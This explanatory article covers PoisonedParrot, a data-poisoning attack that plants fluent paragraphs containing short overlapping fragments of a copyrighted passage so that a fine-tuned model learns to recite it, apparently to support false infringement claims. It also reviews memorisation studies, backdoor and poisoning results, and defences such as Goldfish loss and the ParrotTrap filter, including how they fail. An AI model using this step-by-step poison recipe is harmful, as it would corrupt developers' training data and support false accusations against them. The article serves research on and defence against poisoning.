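# PoisonedParrot: data poisoning that makes language models emit copyrighted text

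## How the poisoned samples are made

PoisonedParrot is a data poisoning attack on large language models. An attacker adds texts to the training data that look like ordinary prose but each contain a few consecutive words from a copyrighted passage. A model trained on enough of these texts becomes much more likely to produce something close to the passage, even though no single training text contains all of it.

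*PoisonedParrot* (Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan et al., 2025) describes the attack in full and appeared at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues first presented the attack as a poster at the Safe Generative AI workshop at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. Seven of the eight authors, including first author Michael-Andrei Panaitescu-Liess and last author Furong Huang, were at the University of Maryland, and the eighth, Yigitcan Kaya, was at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

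### Training, memorisation and poisoning

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training goes through a body of text and adjusts the model's parameters so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. The number that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of L tokens t₁ … t_L it is

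loss = −(1/L) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

or, in words, the average surprise at each token given the tokens before it. The attacker in this story never touches that rule, only some of the text it runs on.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining uses a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as health records or conversations. PoisonedParrot presents the attack as a threat to pretraining, because nobody can vet every document in a web-scale corpus, but tests it only on fine-tuning.

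A model has memorised a text if a suitable prompt can make it generate a near copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) caution that this does not mean the model "contains" its training data in a form from which anyone could retrieve an arbitrary document. Repetition makes memorisation much more likely, so many developers deduplicate their data before training. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, describe a common method that deletes repeated runs of 50 tokens or more.

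Data poisoning means planting training text to change what a model learns. Researchers had already used it to make code-completion models suggest vulnerable code, and to install backdoors, which are bad behaviours that a particular input triggers. PoisonedParrot instead uses it to make models memorise copyrighted text.

### The false accusation

The attacker wants to accuse a developer of training on a certain text, the target, when the developer never used it or had filtered it out. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues have in mind copyright trolls, who enforce copyrights opportunistically, and often maliciously, for money. Trolls have a motive because courts often make defendants who lose copyright cases pay, and copyright holders already search public models for evidence.

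The attacker needs samples that pass for ordinary text and do not contain the target text, but still enable the model to recite it. If the attacker simply posted many copies of the target online for a developer's crawler to collect, a developer who filters out protected texts, or merely deduplicates, would remove most of them. Any copies that got through would also make it true that the developer trained on the copyrighted text, as the attacker's accusation claims.

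To make the poisons, the attacker needs only the target text, a window size, a poison budget and a general-purpose language model to write them. None of these depends on the victim's model, code or other data. The poisons must also end up in the training set, which the authors assume by putting them there themselves. They cite earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and others on the feasibility of poisoning web-scale datasets. That work supports the pretraining scenario more than the fine-tuning scenario they tested, because a developer usually chooses the fine-tuning set, and the attacker would have to get poisons making up 2% of it past that developer.

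### From target to poison

The procedure has four steps.

1. Slide a window of c words along the target, one word at a time. The first window holds words 1 to c, the second holds words 2 to c + 1, and so on, which gives n − c + 1 windows for a target of n words. The authors tried values of c from 3 to 7.
2. For each window, prompt an off-the-shelf model for one paragraph of at least 32 words that contains the window's words verbatim. The authors used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.
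3. Check the result. If the fragment is missing or the paragraph is too short, prompt again, up to a maximum number of tries. Otherwise crop the paragraph at random to the length of the other training samples, keeping the fragment inside.
4. Go on to the next window, return to the start after the last one, and repeat until the budget is spent.

(The printed pseudocode, Algorithm 1, omits the line that moves the window forward, though the prose and the examples leave no doubt about the intention.)

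PoisonedParrot illustrates this with a sentence from a book whose narrator is having doubts about a screenplay. The sentence contains the words "before I start questioning not just the premise". With c = 3, the first windows are "before I start", "I start questioning" and "start questioning not". The paragraphs the model wrote around the windows have nothing to do with screenplays. It put "I start questioning" in a scene set in a dimly lit alley, "start questioning not" in a passage about a woman who comes to doubt her colleagues' motives after an incident, and a later window, "just the premise", in a sentence about unknown particles surrounding the world.

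Some of the poisoned samples are clumsily written. The sample for "not just the" begins "techniques not just the traditional art forms", though plenty of text on the web is no better. Some samples also share more consecutive words with the target text than planned. The sample for "questioning not just" happens to continue with "the", as the target does, so it contains four consecutive target words instead of three.

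The abstract describes a model that "has not been directly trained on" the protected material, and it would be easy to conclude that the poisons contain none of it. They do. Every poison quotes the target verbatim: at least 3 of its 32 words at c = 3, and 7 of 32 at c = 7. Between them the poisons quote the entire target many times over. What no poison contains is the passage itself, or anything much longer than one window. (This repeated quotation is also the pattern that the authors' own filter, ParrotTrap, looks for.)

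Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also tried embedding non-consecutive words from the target. They report that consecutive words worked significantly better, but give no figures for the comparison.

### How often each fragment appears

PoisonedParrot does not report how many poisons contain each fragment of the target text, but its figures allow an estimate. The fine-tuning set has about 40,000 samples, so at the highest poison rate, 2%, about 800 are poisons. A 32-word target has 26 overlapping seven-word fragments (c = 7), so each fragment appears in about 31 poisons (800 / 26).

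Thirty exact copies of the target would show the model each seven-word fragment 30 times, almost the same number as the 800 poisoned samples do. Disguising the text therefore takes about 27 times as many samples. Since the model sees each fragment about equally often either way, it is not so surprising that the measured effect was comparable to that of 30 copies.

The window size barely changes these figures. At c = 3 there are 30 windows, and each fragment appears in about 27 poisoned samples. Halving the poison rate to 1% halves the number of appearances, to roughly 15 at c = 7 and 13 at c = 3.

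None of this carries over easily to pretraining. SlimPajama, an open pretraining corpus, has 627 billion tokens, so poisoning 2% of it would take about 12.5 billion tokens. An attacker might hope that a few hundred poisoned samples would be enough, whatever their share of the corpus, but PoisonedParrot does not test this.

### Why the fragments join up

The simplest explanation for the effect is next-token training, although Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did not test a mechanism. With c = 3 again, a poison built around "I start questioning" raises the probability of "questioning" after "I start", and another built around "start questioning not" raises the probability of "not" after "start questioning". When someone later prompts the model with the opening of the target passage, each word it generates becomes context for the next, so it can continue through the passage after training only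 on short, overlapping pieces of it.

Each poison also teaches the model a wrong continuation, because the paragraph departs from the target text where the fragment ends. After "I start questioning", for example, the alley scene continues with "the choices". But these wrong continuations vary from one paragraph to the next, while the right one recurs. Two adjacent words from the middle of the target appear together in c − 1 of the c-word windows, and the target's next word follows them in c − 2 of those. That is one window in two at c = 3 and five in six at c = 7. The longer windows also give the model up to six words of target context for each prediction instead of two, which should help after phrases like "of the", where many different words could come next.

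Shilov and colleagues at Imperial College London found independent evidence that models assemble a text from imperfect pieces, an effect they call "mosaic memory". They generated 200 artificial passages of 100 tokens each and planted a random half of them in public-domain books. Each planted passage appeared ten times, once exactly and nine times with some tokens replaced. They then continued pretraining GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, on these books and used membership inference, which estimates from a model's output probabilities whether a text was in its training data.

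Their measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly picked planted passage gets a more member-like score than a randomly picked passage that the researchers left out. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For each result, they also calculated how much one altered copy added to memorisation, as a fraction of what one more exact copy would have added.

| Tokens replaced in each of the nine altered copies | AUC | Value of one altered copy, in exact copies |
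|---|---|---|
| 0 (ten exact copies) | 0.964 | 1 |
| 10 of 100 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 100 of 100 (only the one exact copy remains) | 0.612 | 0 |

Nine copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced had the same effect as about six exact copies. Even copies with half their tokens replaced had some effect.

Another of their experiments is closer to PoisonedParrot. They cut a passage into equal pieces and scattered them through the training data, so that two pieces would rarely appear in the same context. Pieces of 20 tokens had 0.48 of the effect of an exact copy, and pieces of 10 tokens had 0.31. Ten tokens is roughly seven or eight English words, about the size of PoisonedParrot's largest window. The pieces also did not overlap, so the model had even less information for joining them.

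Wording mattered more than meaning. Paraphrases by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, counted as 0.34 of an exact copy and those by a small Llama model as only 0.13. Paraphrases that shared more word sequences with the original counted for more. When the researchers shuffled a passage so that a tenth of its token pairs changed their relative order, it counted as about 0.53 of an exact copy. Both findings fit PoisonedParrot's results. Fragments work in paragraphs about alleys and particles because the surrounding topic matters little, and they work better when the words keep their original order.

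The analogy is limited because Shilov and colleagues always included one exact copy of each planted passage in the training data. They measured how altered copies reinforce a text that the model was also trained on in full, whereas PoisonedParrot never gives the model the full target text. Recognising a passage is also much easier than reciting it. Even after training on ten exact copies, GPT-Neo 1.3B reproduced only 4 of the 100 planted passages word for word when prompted with the first half of each. But altered copies did make its output more like the original. Its average BLEU score, which measures textual overlap from 0 to 1, was 0.062 after one exact copy, 0.108 after one exact copy and nine copies with ten tokens replaced in each, and 0.175 after ten exact copies.

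Liu and colleagues, who cite PoisonedParrot as concurrent work, tried almost the same method with less success. They cut targets of about 250 tokens into overlapping chunks, padded the chunks with random tokens, and fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on them. The models mostly failed to complete the target with chunks of 25 tokens, and only some succeeded with chunks of 100. The size of the overlap made little difference.

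PoisonedParrot probably succeeded with much smaller fragments than Liu and colleagues used partly because its target passages were shorter. A seven-word window covers more than a fifth of a 32-word passage, while a 25-token chunk covers a tenth of a 250-token one, and a model has more chances to go wrong when reproducing a longer passage. Liu and colleagues also set a stricter standard for success, requiring a single completion at least 90% similar to the original, whereas PoisonedParrot took the best of 10,000. The padding differed as well, since Liu and colleagues used random tokens and PoisonedParrot used fluent prose. It is hard to say how much each of these differences contributed.

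Liu and colleagues had far more success with samples that spanned the whole target but replaced about half its tokens with random ones, at different positions each time. Even their smallest model then completed the target verbatim. Non-consecutive words failed in PoisonedParrot, but a poison there has room for only a handful of the target's words, whereas each of Liu's samples kept about half the target in order. Liu's samples also look like garbage to a human reader. PoisonedParrot's samples pass for prose, but to do so each can contain very little of the target. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues list the 32-word length among their limitations, and the failure of 25-token chunks on longer texts is a reason to doubt that fragments of three to seven words could make a model reproduce a full page.

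## Testing whether the attack works

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023. They repeated the main test on five models from Meta's older OPT family, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. All the tests used fine-tuning, and all six models are small and old by 2026 standards.

### The fine-tuning experiment

The training text came from BookMIA, a benchmark made of paragraphs from copyrighted books. The researchers used only books published after the models were released, so the models had almost certainly not seen them in pretraining. They set aside half of this text for later checks and cut the rest into about 40,000 samples of 32 words each. They picked one sample at random as the target and removed every other sample from the same book, so that the model could not learn names or events that would help it guess the passage.

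Each model trained on this data for one epoch (a single pass) in batches of 64 samples. At a 2% poison rate, nearly three quarters of the roughly 625 batches contain at least one poisoned sample, so small pieces of the target appear throughout training.

The authors compared the poisoned models with two kinds of model trained without poisons: a clean model whose training data did not include the target, and models trained on 20, 30 or 40 exact copies of it, as might happen if a developer did no filtering. The authors treat the exact copies as an upper bound on what a disguised attack could achieve.

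The scores are averages over three random seeds. The paper does not say whether each seed had its own target, so a result may rest on three passages or only one.

### What the scores measure

The authors tested each model by giving it the first 8 words of the target and generating 10,000 completions. They scored each completion against the remaining 24 words and kept the highest score. The model sampled from its 40 most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and 0.7 is an ordinary setting.

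The main measure, Rouge-L, is based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Suppose a model fills in 24 missing words and gets the first 10 right, the next four wrong, and the last 10 right. The longest common subsequence is 20 words, so the score is 20/24, or 0.83, although the longest unbroken quotation is only 10 words.

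Chance overlap alone can also lift the score well above zero. A completion about something else might share six small words with the target, such as "the", "of" and "to", in the right order, and score 6/24, or 0.25, without copying anything. This is why comparing against the clean model matters, especially when the score is the best of 10,000 attempts.

The authors also used two other measures. Edit similarity counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. BERT similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning, so a close paraphrase also scores well.

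The best of 10,000 completions shows what a model can produce, but not what it usually produces. If a single completion has probability p of reaching some score, the chance that at least one of 10,000 does so is

1 − (1 − p)^10,000.

For p = 1/10,000 this probability is 63%, and for p = 3/10,000 it is 95%. A model can therefore score high even if it almost never produces the passage for an ordinary user. The poisoned model's higher score than the clean one is still meaningful, since both get the same number of attempts. An accuser looking for evidence can also generate 10,000 completions and show only the best.

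### Results on Llama-7B and OPT

At a 2% poison rate, the poisoned Llama-7B produced text much closer to the target than the clean model did. Its scores were comparable to those of models trained on 30 or 40 exact copies. That comparison is the most useful measure of the effect's size, because the paper shows the scores only in charts without values. The paper does not report how often a model got all 24 words right.

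The attack still worked at poison rates of 1.5% and 1%, but less well. PoisonedParrot also describes windows of five to seven words as stronger than shorter ones, which fits the idea that a longer fragment gives the model more context for predicting each next word.

To check whether the result depended on taking the best completion, PoisonedParrot averages the scores of all 10,000 instead. It reports that this did not change its conclusions at poison rates of 1% and 1.5%. That is reassuring, because a few high-scoring completions could hardly move an average of 10,000. But the average does not give the chance that any one completion is a near copy, because it can rise when some completions copy a lot and the rest copy nothing.

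Two further results are harder to explain. At a temperature of 1.4, the attack consistently beat 30 exact copies. On the OPT models, it beat the exact copies by a large margin, even with only 125 million parameters, although small models usually memorise less. So the exact copies were not an upper bound. Repetition can't explain the attack's advantage either, since each fragment appears 40 times in 40 exact copies but only about 30 times in the poisons.

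A possible explanation, not tested in the paper, is that exact copies teach the model each word only in its original context. One wrong word early in a completion then leaves the model in a context it has never seen. The poisons put the same fragments into hundreds of unrelated paragraphs, which may teach the model to continue a fragment whatever came before it. It could then return to the passage after a mistake. Mistakes are more common at high temperatures and in small models, where the poisons did best. If this explanation is right, a poisoned model would tend to produce stretches of the target with errors between them. Such text would score high on Rouge-L but fail a test for exact copies.

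To check for side effects, the authors used MAUVE, which measures how closely a model's output as a whole resembles real text. Poisoned and clean models scored about the same, and both did better than Llama-7B before fine-tuning. The result was similar on the half of the book text that the authors had set aside. The similar scores are not surprising, since the poisons are fluent paragraphs and make up at most 2% of the data. A developer would therefore not notice the attack from the general quality of the model's prose. The authors did not report tests of other abilities, such as answering questions.

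### Why a similar attack failed on longer texts

Liu and colleagues mostly failed to make models join 25-token chunks. Their targets were longer than PoisonedParrot's, their padding was random and their standard for success was stricter, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

| | Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, chunking |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 32 words | About 250 tokens |
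| Unrelated text in each sample | 78% (c = 7) to 91% (c = 3), fluent prose | About 90% with 25-token chunks, random tokens |
| Training data | About 800 poisons among 40,000 samples | Up to 2,000 altered samples and nothing else |
| Appearances of each fragment | About 30 | About 150 (25-token chunks overlapping by 5) |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Prompt | First quarter of the target | First half |
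| Score | Best of 10,000 sampled completions | One completion, always taking the likeliest token |

(The percentages and the numbers of appearances are calculated from the published settings.)

Several of these differences should have made Liu's task easier. Liu's models were trained on each chunk about five times as often, had no other training data and got a longer prompt. The share of unrelated text was about the same as in PoisonedParrot with three-word windows.

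The kind of unrelated text may matter more than the amount. Liu and colleagues say the random tokens make the task hard and noisy. A model cannot predict random tokens, so they produce large errors that have nothing to do with the target. It can already predict much of a fluent paragraph, so training on one changes its parameters relatively little.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, was 50 times higher in PoisonedParrot than in Liu's work. PoisonedParrot also used about ten times as many updates. These differences probably helped, but a low learning rate cannot fully explain Liu's failure, because their other methods worked at the same rate.

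One of those methods was to replace about half the target's tokens at random. Another was to flip letters between upper and lower case, so that "This is a string" might become "THIS Is A stRing". A person can still read the text, but a model's tokeniser splits it into different tokens. For one target, the altered samples had almost no runs of four tokens in common with the original. Models from Google's Gemma-2 family and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family still learned to complete the passage, ignoring case. Combining the two methods also worked, though less often with small models. Larger models generally did better at the same settings.

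These successes show that a model can recover a 250-token text without seeing any long run of its tokens. They do not help PoisonedParrot's attacker much, because every case-flipped sample is the entire protected text, and a developer who converts the data to lower case before filtering would find it immediately.

Someone could find out fairly easily which difference matters by running Liu's chunking experiment with fluent padding, or by scoring the existing models on the best of 10,000 completions.

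### Evidence from pretraining

PoisonedParrot's larger threat is to pretraining, where the evidence is indirect. Liu and colleagues ran a pretraining experiment that removed text instead of adding poison. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then checked whether the model, given 25 of the first 50 tokens of each training document, produced the other 25 exactly. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. They deleted these sequences from the data, retrained the model from scratch and repeated the test.

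| What they deleted | Training tokens left | Sequences the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches of all 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Anything sharing 20 consecutive tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| Anything sharing 10 consecutive tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Anything sharing 5 consecutive tokens | 69% | 1.1% |

The 40% figure was consistent across training runs. In five runs with exact deletion, the share ranged from about 40% to 44%, though only 23% of the sequences survived in all five.

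Near copies, which are common on the web, explain most of the survivors under exact deletion. One surviving sequence came from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, and the training data still contained versions of it with small differences in wording or punctuation. Liu and colleagues searched for neighbours of a few randomly chosen survivors and found near copies every time. Under the strictest filter, the survivors were mostly patterns that any competent model could continue, such as the alphabet or the ten times table.

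This experiment shows that a model can sometimes produce a text even after it is deleted from the training data, but the near copies that remained were far longer than PoisonedParrot's fragments. The strictest filter is more relevant because it left only runs of up to four tokens, or about three English words, from the deleted sequences. The model almost never reproduced the original from these unless the text was predictable anyway. This is only mild evidence that the attack would not work with very short windows, because nobody had deliberately repeated those fragments dozens of times.

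In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-deletion condition on an open model, OLMo-2-1B. They removed 1,000 memorised sequences and retrained the model on 210 billion tokens. The retrained model still completed 74.4% of the removed sequences. Many of the memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in numerous slightly different versions. This may explain why the figure is higher than Liu's.

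The same training run included an experiment closer to PoisonedParrot. Bordt and Pawelczyk split news articles into seven paragraphs each and scattered the paragraphs through the pretraining data. In some cases they made 100 copies of an article and split each one differently. They report no results for this experiment, and a paragraph is much longer than PoisonedParrot's seven-word fragments. But their main contribution is a way to run many experiments in one training run, which could include a test of PoisonedParrot. They ran ten at once while changing only 1.8% of the tokens.

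In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) planted a secret in language models during pretraining, to give dataset owners a way to prove that someone had trained on their data. The secret was a prompt of 256 random tokens followed by a response of one to ten random tokens. The secret itself never appeared in the training data. Instead, they used their own model to search for other texts that would push a model's parameters in the same direction as training on the secret would. With less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned, models of up to 1.4 billion parameters learned the response, and further training on a billion clean tokens did not remove it. *PoisonedParrot* did not test whether its effect survives later training.

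This is the strongest evidence that a model can learn a particular sequence in pretraining without ever seeing it. But the method is very different from PoisonedParrot's. The poisons here take a lot of computation to optimise, and they look like nonsense, so simple quality filters catch them. The task is also easier than reciting 24 words of prose, because the response is at most ten tokens long and the main measure counts a token as correct if it is among the model's 20 most likely choices.

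Bouaziz and colleagues also tried a cruder method that is more like PoisonedParrot. They put one token from the secret prompt and one from the response into a sample of otherwise random tokens. They took the idea from Haonan Wang and colleagues' attack on image generators, which splits a copyrighted picture into parts and puts each part into a different training image. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues call that attack the closest work to their own. The token pairs did poorly in text. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the probability of getting such a good result by chance was about 1 in 650, compared with less than 1 in 10⁵⁴ for the optimised poisons. This does not show that PoisonedParrot would fail in pretraining, because its fragments are consecutive words in fluent text and its poison rate is hundreds of times higher.

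An attacker could not realistically poison 1% or 2% of the open web, so it matters whether a fixed number of poisoned documents could be enough regardless of how much clean data there is. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This held for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough at any model size.

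Comparing PoisonedParrot's 800 poisons with Anthropic's 250 is misleading, because almost any string of random tokens counts as gibberish, while a passage has only one right word at each step. Anthropic's trigger was also a rare phrase, so the clean data taught the model little about what should follow it. PoisonedParrot's fragments include phrases like "not just the", which appears all over the web followed by thousands of different words. About 30 poisons could easily have little effect among so many competing examples. A fine-tuning set of 40,000 short samples contains far fewer of them. Seven-word fragments are rarer and might work better in pretraining, but that is a guess. Anthropic cautions that it is unclear whether a fixed number of documents would be enough for more complex behaviours.

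## Finding the poison and limiting what the model memorises

### Searching for copies

To keep a protected text out of a model, a developer would normally start by searching the training data for it. To find near-copies too, the developer can score every sample by its similarity to the text and delete those that score above a threshold.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured how similar their poisons were to the target, using Rouge-L, edit similarity and BERT similarity. For comparison, they also scored paraphrases of the target written by the same model that wrote the poisons. The poisons were considerably less similar to the target than the paraphrases were, so a filter that catches paraphrases could still miss the poisons.

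Deduplication misses the poisons too. A whole poison has only about 43 tokens, fewer than the 50-token repeats that developers commonly delete, and two poisons built around the same fragment rarely share more than about ten tokens in a row. Deduplication also does little against other kinds of planted text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated posting short texts, 37.5 words long on average, as comments on web pages, then ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Removing duplicate documents did not change how many planted texts got through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that feed junk text to AI companies' web crawlers. Deduplication removed only 16 of 525 archived pages from two of these tools, which rarely serve the same text twice.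 PoisonedParrot likewise writes a new paragraph for each poison.

Searching for shorter overlaps can work if the developer knows which texts to protect. Liu and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers counted eight matching tokens as an overlap when checking their training data for test questions. The same rule would find most poisons with seven-word windows but almost none with three-word windows. Searching for shorter matches would find those too, but it would also flag a lot of harmless text. Liu's five-token filter removed 31% of the data. The developer would also need a copy of every text an attacker might choose, including obscure ones.

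### Perplexity and quality filters

Other filters look for unusual text, whatever its topic. One measure of how unusual text is to a model is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Some poisons contain strange strings that raise perplexity, so a developer can try deleting the samples with the highest values.

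Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested this with Pythia-6.9B, an open model. They counted how many clean and poisoned samples the filter removed at each threshold. No threshold separated the two, and those that removed most of the poisoned samples also removed most of the clean ones. They got similar results with Llama-7B as the scoring model and with other random seeds.

This is expected, because a language model wrote the poisons by choosing likely words, and perplexity measures how likely those words are under another language model. The target fragment may be a little unlikely where it joins the paragraph, but averaging over about 40 tokens obscures this. Human writing can easily have higher perplexity. Zhang and colleagues measured text from Poison Fountain, a service that generates documents with deliberate errors for crawlers to collect. Its median perplexity was 31, compared with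 42 for FineWeb, a widely used corpus of filtered web pages.

Filters that use the training loss directly have the same weakness. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Poisons made up 1% of the 10,000 samples used to fine-tune Llama-7B. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of them, about as many as discarding half at random would.

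More elaborate filters have not done much better against other attacks. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests anomaly detectors and a language model that judges quality on 100 poisons mixed with 5,040 ordinary maths examples, which is close to PoisonedParrot's highest poison rate. Most set-ups found no poisons, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding every poison with no false alarms. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a poisoning attack survived even a judge that had a full description of the attack and its target. PoisonedParrot would be easier to catch in that situation, because anyone who knows the target text can search for fragments of it.

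### Goldfish loss

Instead of removing the poisons, a developer can change the training so that the model memorises less. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed leaving some tokens out of the loss:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Gᵢ is 0 for each token that the method skips and 1 for every other token, and |G| is the number of tokens that are not skipped. The model still receives the skipped tokens as context but is never trained to predict them, so if it later starts to reproduce the passage, it will probably get at least one of them wrong.

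The method must skip the same tokens every time a passage appears. If it skipped different tokens each time, the model would eventually learn them all, much as Liu's models learned passages from samples with different tokens replaced each time. Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash, a function that turns an input into a random-looking number that is always the same for that input. They hash the h tokens before each token, scale the result to between 0 and 1, and skip the token if the scaled value is below 1/k. With k = 4, this skips about a quarter of all tokens.

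In an extreme test, a 7-billion-parameter model made 100 training passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them with ordinary training and none with Goldfish loss at k = 4.

A small h would make the model worse at reproducing common phrases. At h = 7, for example, it might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power" with "Power". Hans and colleagues chose h = 13 because particular 13-token sequences are uncommon enough that a model seldom needs to memorise them.

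PoisonedParrot remained largely effective against goldfish loss at h = 13 and h = 7. It worked only slightly less well at h = 3, a setting that would be impractical for most developers. As long as the attack's window was shorter than h, goldfish loss protected models trained on 30 or 40 exact copies better than it protected poisoned models.

The difference arises because the hash depends on the 13 tokens before each word. In exact copies, those tokens are the same each time, so the method either always skips a given word or never does. In the poisons, they include part of an unrelated paragraph that differs each time, so with k = 4 the method would skip a given word of the target in about a quarter of the poisons and train on it in the rest.

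The same reasoning suggests why h = 3 doesn't stop the attack either. Suppose each word is one token. In a seven-word window, the last four words each have three target words before them, so the hash treats them consistently. But the windows overlap, so each of those words also appears near the start of other windows, where the preceding three tokens include filler. The model can still learn the word there, with one or two target words as context.

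Short passages are also harder to protect. In a worked example by Hans and colleagues with k = 3, a model predicts memorised tokens with probability 0.999 and guesses skipped ones with probability 0.95. Goldfish loss cuts the model's chance of reciting 256 tokens perfectly from 77% to 1%, but its chance of reciting 16 tokens perfectly falls only from 98% to 75%. PoisonedParrot's models had to produce 24 words, about 32 tokens, and got 10,000 attempts.

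Goldfish loss reduces memorisation of exact copies in large pretraining runs. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary training scored above 0.95 on Rouge-L for most passages it had seen 128 times, while models trained with Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, describes using it to train models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. These models generally reproduced passages planted up to 128 times no better than passages they had never seen.

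The Apertus team tested 10,672 passages from old books, and the models closely reproduced only 22, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which exist online in many layouts. Apertus hashes the previous 50 tokens (h = 50), so one extra line break among them is enough to change the hash. An entire PoisonedParrot poison is shorter than 50 tokens, so Apertus's settings would almost never treat a target word the same way across poisons. They also skip only 2% of tokens.

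*Memorization Sinks* (2025) tries to confine memorised sequences to neurons set aside for them. The method also depends on recognising repetitions, and it became less effective when half the labels that identify repeated texts were wrong. It would probably have trouble with poisons that look like 800 different texts. For fine-tuning, *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that a training penalty based on n-grams did slightly better than Goldfish loss, with 5.45% of samples memorised compared with 6.05% for Goldfish loss. We can't tell from those figures whether the penalty would stop a model from assembling a passage that no sample contains.

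### ParrotTrap

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also built their own filter, ParrotTrap, which does not require knowing the target. It relies on the attacker having to put each fragment into many poisons.

1. Split each training sample into overlapping n-grams. The authors tried two and three words.
2. For each sample, find the largest number x such that at least x of its n-grams each appear in at least x other samples. This is the sample's score. (Academics will recognise the h-index, which counts papers and citations in the same way.)
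3. Remove every sample whose score is above a chosen threshold.

A poison with a window of c words contains c − n + 1 n-grams from the target. With three-word n-grams (trigrams) and c = 7, that makes five. At a 2% poison rate, each of the five appears in at least about 30 other poisons, so the sample's score is at least 5. At c = 3, a poison contains one trigram from the target, so its score is only guaranteed to be at least 1.

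The rest of the paragraph can also raise the score, because it contains common trigrams such as "one of the", but clean samples contain these too, so detection depends on how much the fragment adds. Seven target words can add up to five points, while three can add at most one, so ParrotTrap should catch large windows and miss small ones. Halving the poison rate would not help the attacker avoid detection, since each trigram would still appear in about 15 poisons.

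With trigrams and windows of five to seven words, ParrotTrap could remove over 85% of the poisons while removing less than 20% of the clean samples. It separated the two poorly at smaller windows, where the attack is also weaker. Bigrams gave similar results.

Even so, most of the samples ParrotTrap removes would be clean. In a set of 40,000 samples containing 800 poisons, it would catch about 680 of the poisons. If it also removed 20% of the clean samples, or nearly 8,000, about nine in ten removed samples would be clean. At a 1% poison rate, the share would be about 24 in 25.

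Losing those samples seems to do little harm to the model. Training on filtered data for c = 7 changed MAUVE, a measure of text quality, by between −0.017 and +0.007. A developer with data to spare might well accept the loss, but a high detection score is weak evidence that any particular sample is a poison.

A second pass over the flagged samples could help, although the paper does not test one. The developer could look for shared trigrams that overlap to form a longer passage. Common phrases like "one of the" should not form one, while the fragments in the poisons would together reconstruct the target. At c = 3 each poison contains only one trigram, but trigrams from different poisons would still overlap.

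The paper does not report whether models trained on the filtered data still produce the target. This is a serious gap, especially since the authors had already trained such models to measure their text quality. If ParrotTrap removes 85% of 800 poisons, 120 remain, and each seven-word fragment still appears about five times. The poison rate would then be about 0.3%, well below the lowest rate the authors tested. The attack would probably be much weaker, but the removal rates alone don't show whether it would fail.

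Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues acknowledge that ParrotTrap can take a lot of computation and that developers lack a reliable way to choose the threshold. *TraceGuard* (2026) partly addresses the threshold problem for data that pairs images with text. It also looks for patterns that poisons share, and adjusts how much to remove without knowing the poison rate. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 configurations but still flagged examples in data that contained no poison.

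Attackers could also evade ParrotTrap by rewording the fragments, because it matches exact words. PoisonedParrot does not test whether the attack would still work with reworded fragments, but Shilov's experiments with paraphrases suggest it would be weaker.

ParrotTrap would need changes to work on pretraining data. In a corpus of billions of documents, almost every ordinary trigram appears in many other documents, so clean pages would score far above 5. Longer n-grams would reduce this problem, but fewer of them would fit inside each fragment.

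### Filtering at pretraining scale

Existing pretraining filters would stop many poisons, but mostly because they reject most pages with comments, poisoned or not. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment aimed at a random web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. Only 3.4% of pages have comments, 71.9% of comments survive the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of the resulting documents pass the quality filters, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments. An attacker who posted only on pages with comments would need about 20,000 comments to get 800 poisons into the training data.

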